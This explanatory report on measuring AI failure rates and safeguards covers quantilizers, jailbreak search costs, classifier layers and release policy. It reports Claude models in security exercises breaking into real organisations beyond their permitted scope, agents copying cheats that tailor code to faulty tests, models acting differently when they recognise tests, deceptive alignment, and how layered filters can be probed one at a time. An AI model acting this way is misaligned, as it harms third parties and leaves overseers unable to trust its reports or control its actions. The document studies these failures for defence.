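Suppose a quantilizer chooses among trading plans of the kind that people write. The plans' profits are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $1,000, except that one plan in a million would make a fortune by crashing the market. A system that picked the most profitable plan would crash the market every time. The table leaves out the profits from the crash plans.

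| Plans the quantilizer chooses from | Average profit | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Top 10% | $2,755 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | $3,665 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | $4,367 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each further step multiplies the risk by ten but adds less profit than the one before. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. This is because a quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

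A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to at most 1%, the same limit as best-of-10,000 sampling. Both methods cap the increase in probability for every action, whereas a KL limit caps only an average.

The cap is much weaker for a system that makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row, each of which a person would take 10% of the time. A person would cause it one time in a million, but a system that picked from the top 10% of actions at every step could cause it every time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Applying the cap to whole plans would avoid the problem, but the system would then have to find and rank complete plans.

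*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing adds little to running the imitation itself. A quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, because finding one action in the top 0.01% by sampling takes about 10,000 tries. Its guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, which in practice would probably be an imitation with the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe.

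Carey adds that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the usefulness score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, since the quantilizer might discard the actions that made the base distribution good on average. In tests on three simple games with flawed scores, quantilizers always did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, which was not the one covered by the theoretical guarantee.

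### Agents that broke into real systems

Agents make hundreds or thousands of decisions in a row, and when one approach fails they try another. Anthropic's assessment covers seven runs in which this behaviour led Claude models to attack real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

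In most of these runs, the intended route had failed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target in one run, then found a real company with nearly the same name. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

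How often such failures turn up depends heavily on where one looks. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found only these seven runs this severe, or about one in 69 million. Its first review, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. That review found three of the four incidents, six runs in all, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later simulated exercises with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

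These figures cover different models, and the simulations counted a wider range of harmful actions. An automated tester was also trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed exercise. But Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

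A single run can also be misleading. In one run, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

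There is some evidence that the decisions are linked. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

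### Failures that spread between agents

When several agents share their work, one agent's failure can make the others more likely to fail. Vaid studied this using programming problems that each had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code.

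Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats in the record to test whether seeing them caused the cheating. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

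Testing agents one at a time would badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, about one would cheat on average, and the chance of 12 or more cheating would be about two in 100 billion. Suppose instead that the agents take turns working on a shared record, and that 94% of those who see an accepted cheat copy it. The chance that at least one of the 16 would have cheated unprompted is 69%, and if that happens early, nearly all the later agents will copy it.

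A shared cheat also reduces how much searching the rest of the team has to do, since only one agent needs to find a method that works. This may be why rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Approval also affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

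In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, ran most of them on one model and used only one kind of task, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

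### Models that can tell a test from real use

Estimating a failure rate from tests assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of tests and never fails on those, but fails on one in 1,000 tasks that it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is then one in a million. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would see no failures 99% of the time, and would conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate was below one in 3,300. The rate in real use would be one in 1,000, more than three times that limit.

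In Anthropic's simulations, the models behaved worse when they treated their surroundings as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These tests may overstate how often the models would do harm in situations they recognised as real.

The Mythos 5 incident shows why this is only partly reassuring. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and it treated only about 1% of what it encountered as evidence of reality. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In reruns from the point where the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time, which rose to 88% when it was given stronger evidence. But it still took steps outside its permitted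 environment in about 45% of reruns, the same share as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the package as planned.

Researchers also worry about a model that behaves well in tests so that it can do harm later. Anthropic found no sign of this in the incidents. The models did not hide their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. However, Anthropic warns that future models may recognise evaluations and behave better in them.

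The Alignment Research Center calls a harmful model that pretends to be harmless *deceptively aligned*, and argues that its rare mistakes could reveal it. Even if the model were extremely good at recognising tests, perhaps once in a trillion inputs it would probably mistake one for a real opportunity to cause harm and take a catastrophic action. That is too rare for a red team to see. A harmless model would do this far less often still, because catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. If developers could calculate such small probabilities from a model's weights, even a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish the two.

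Nobody can yet do this for a large trained model. A deceptive model that responds only to a signal testers cannot imitate may never make the mistake that would reveal it.

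## What each safeguard does to the failure rate and to the cost of search

A safeguard can make failures rarer, harder to find by search, or both. Adding seven switches to the 20-switch lock cuts the failure rate 128-fold, so someone guessing at random needs 128 times as many tries, but someone who can see the lights needs at most seven more flips. Removing the lights instead makes the search far longer but leaves the failure rate unchanged.

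### Making failures rarer

Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold cuts failures in ordinary use by the same factor. An attacker who only repeats the same request needs 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

The same cut may achieve much less against a directed search. Under the geometric bound for a sphere, lowering the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error by only 28%. In the worked example of Wolf and colleagues' mixture model, making bad behaviour 100 times rarer adds only about seven sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. These results cover only the distance to a failure, so finding it could still take much longer if the system gives little feedback.

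### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can increase how much an input must be changed to cause a failure while also making failures more common. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels about 13 times as many unaltered images as the best ordinary one, so random testing alone would make the robust classifier look worse.

With the story filter that Ziegler and colleagues trained, the search time roughly doubled and the measured failure rate did not change.

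Language model developers now report larger gains. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success on Astra, compared with two or three on Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques and reports that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor.

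OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work, and runs new automated attacks. The reruns can only confirm that the model resists jailbreaks someone has already found. The automated attacks are better evidence of how much searching it takes to find a failure, but that evidence is limited by the quality of OpenAI's search methods.

### Guarantees from noise

*Certified robustness* means having a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a system's answer. One method that works for large image classifiers is *randomised smoothing*:

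1. Make many copies of the image, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy and return the most common label.
3. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above a half, no change to the image of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result of the vote.

The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The label loses the most votes if its region has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its share of the votes then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above a half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it gives a guaranteed minimum for that distance, because the answer is a vote over noisy copies.

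No search can succeed within that distance. The theorem holds for any network, even one in which a dishonest developer has planted a backdoor, provided that the user draws the noise. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it protects wrong labels as well as right ones.

The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy. With σ = 0.25, guaranteeing that no change of length 0.5 alters the label of a CIFAR-10 image requires the network to give at least 97.7% of noisy copies the same label. The noise has a length of about 14, so the network has to recognise images under noise about 28 times as large as the attack. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also hides more of the image and causes more mistakes.

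Random testing also limits the guarantee, because sampling is the only practical way to estimate p. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 99.997% on p, which guarantees a distance of 4.01σ. With ten million copies, the guaranteed distance is 4.99σ, so 100 times as many samples extend it by only 24%.

A change within the usual limit of 8 steps per pixel value can have a length of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, ruling out a failure from such a change would require all but one in about 570 billion noisy copies to agree. A tester would need about 1.7 trillion copies of a single image to confirm that.

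Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, so a guarantee about small changes offers little protection. Quantilizers cap how much more likely the system's own search can make a failure, but they do not restrict an outside attacker.

### Classifiers around a language model

Companies can also leave the model as it is and add classifiers that block harmful prompts and answers. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic offered rewards for breaking it, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

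*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated version of this design with three newer ones. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

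| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All the attempts came from people trying to break the systems, so the third column measures how much searching it takes to find a failure, not how often ordinary users encounter one.

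The production system starts with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's own activations that takes almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier. The clearest gain is the almost 30-fold drop in compute. The gain in security is less certain because testers found only one vulnerability in the production system. If it had been as easy to break as the previous design, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

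The search for universal jailbreaks also suggests progress. Testers found four methods that worked for all eight questions against the previous design, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found none against the production system in about 1,736 hours. If such discoveries come at a steady average rate, the rule of three implies that testers like these would need more than about 580 hours per discovery. However, paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, and experts outside the reward programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

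A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the classifiers wrongly block at most one query in 2,000. Wrongful blocks are more common in areas where harmful and harmless requests look alike. In cybersecurity, for instance, someone who asks for flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. AISI notes that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to block without hindering useful work.

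According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the safeguards cover more subjects. Some of these interventions were deliberate false alarms, because the classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a *safety margin* (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only this band, and would have to search further to find a dangerous failure.

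Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without narrowing the safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that passed about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. If protection stayed the same, most of the earlier interventions had added nothing to safety. For Fable 5.1, which is more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider margin but still reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

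### Layers

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and either can block a request. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of harmful requests get past both. But false alarms add up. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block almost 0.1%.

Filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and half of the requests that one misses also get past the other, the pair misses 0.5%. That is 50 times the 0.01% that independent filters would miss. Using different kinds of filter helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and a classifier together stopped more than either did alone.

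Two classifiers in sequence can miss more harmful requests than either would alone. To save computing, some designs show the second classifier only what the first flags, so a harmful request gets through when either one misses it. If each misses 1% of the harmful requests it sees, together they miss almost 2%. Developers therefore make the first classifier oversensitive and rely on the second to remove the false alarms.

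Even with independent filters, the number of tries a search needs multiplies only if the searcher can't learn about the filters one at a time. Suppose the lock's 20 switches come in two groups of ten. Without lights, a searcher may have to try all 1,048,576 settings. If a light comes on when the whole first group is right, the searcher needs at most 1,024 tries for each group, or 2,048 in total. The failure rate is the same in both cases.

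If two independent filters each let through one attempt in 100, a searcher who learns only whether an attempt got past both needs 10,000 attempts on average, while one who can work on the filters separately needs about 200. Developers can make it harder to work on the filters separately by giving the same response whichever one blocks a request. But honest users also benefit from knowing what went wrong, and Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when its classifiers have blocked a request.

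### Limits, bans and patches

Some safeguards make search harder without changing how often the model fails. With a limit of 100 attempts per account per day, a search that needs 10,000 attempts takes 100 days on one account or one day on 100 accounts, but each attempt is as likely to succeed as before.

Account bans work in a similar way. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then about 1%, so an attacker needs about 100 accounts on average, but still about 1,000 attempts.

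A company has to notice misuse before it can ban an account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, they have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

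A 1% false alarm rate is too high for automatic bans. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce about 78 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk, which is milder than banning them. Most of the extra refusals then fall on the people most likely to be searching for a jailbreak.

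Patching a jailbreak removes one route to failure. If a model has 100 equally easy-to-find jailbreaks, blocking one makes the next search only about 1% longer. When Wang and colleagues patched KataGo's first weakness, for example, they soon trained an opponent that found another. But a patch also stops the jailbreak from working for everyone who has copied it, so attackers have to keep searching for new ones. For this reason, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, rewards people who report them, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

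Patches can have side effects. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks one reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Limits, bans and patches do not protect a model whose weights are public. People run such a model on their own computers, so nobody can count their attempts, close their accounts or update their copies. AISI adds that users can switch off separate classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

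Developers can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. It also found that recent open models match the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on the best closed models can therefore delay misuse, which the institute says gives society time to prepare.

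### Deciding what to release

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The order came after Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

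Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible currently, and that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch successful ones by monitoring. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

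Regulators could require a low measured failure rate, a minimum level of effort needed to break the system, or a worst-case guarantee. Which of these is enough depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

A measured failure rate is useful for estimating accidents in ordinary use. Suppose a company's model gives 10 billion answers a year, and the company accepts an average of $1 million a year in damage from failures.

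| Damage per failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 30 trillion |

The company could test for the least costly failures before release. But for failures that cost $1 million each, it would need as many tests as the model gives answers in three years, so it would have to rely on forecasts or an analysis of the model's internals.

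For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find a failure matters more than the failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make public contracts conditional on meeting FAR.AI's minimum standard, which covers attacks that developers already know how to stop.

Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a model if a jailbreak cost $300, but only ten would if it cost $14,000. If each did $10,000 of damage, the higher price would cut the total damage from $10 million to $100,000, which might be acceptable. But ten would be far too many if each could start an epidemic, and any one of them could share the jailbreak with the 990 people deterred by the price.

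The argument for a worst-case guarantee is strongest for harm on that scale, but nobody can give one for a large language model. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule against any such jailbreak would have blocked them all. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later found one in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. Testers, including AISI, had found none in Fable 5 when the government acted in June 2026, but Anthropic considers it likely that someone eventually will. Even without a guarantee, developers can keep the most dangerous abilities from most users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, one with strong safeguards for the public and one with easier access for organisations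 that pass a check.

Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to distinguish these cases. It grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends partly on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, could have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw.

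Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable for a single release, but it can weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model rate as less serious on this scale. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest model.

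Testers also need enough time to establish a minimum search time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Five people working eight hours a day for five days put in 200 hours. If they find no jailbreak, they can conclude from the rule of three only that searchers like them need more than about 67 hours on average, even if the true average is in the thousands.
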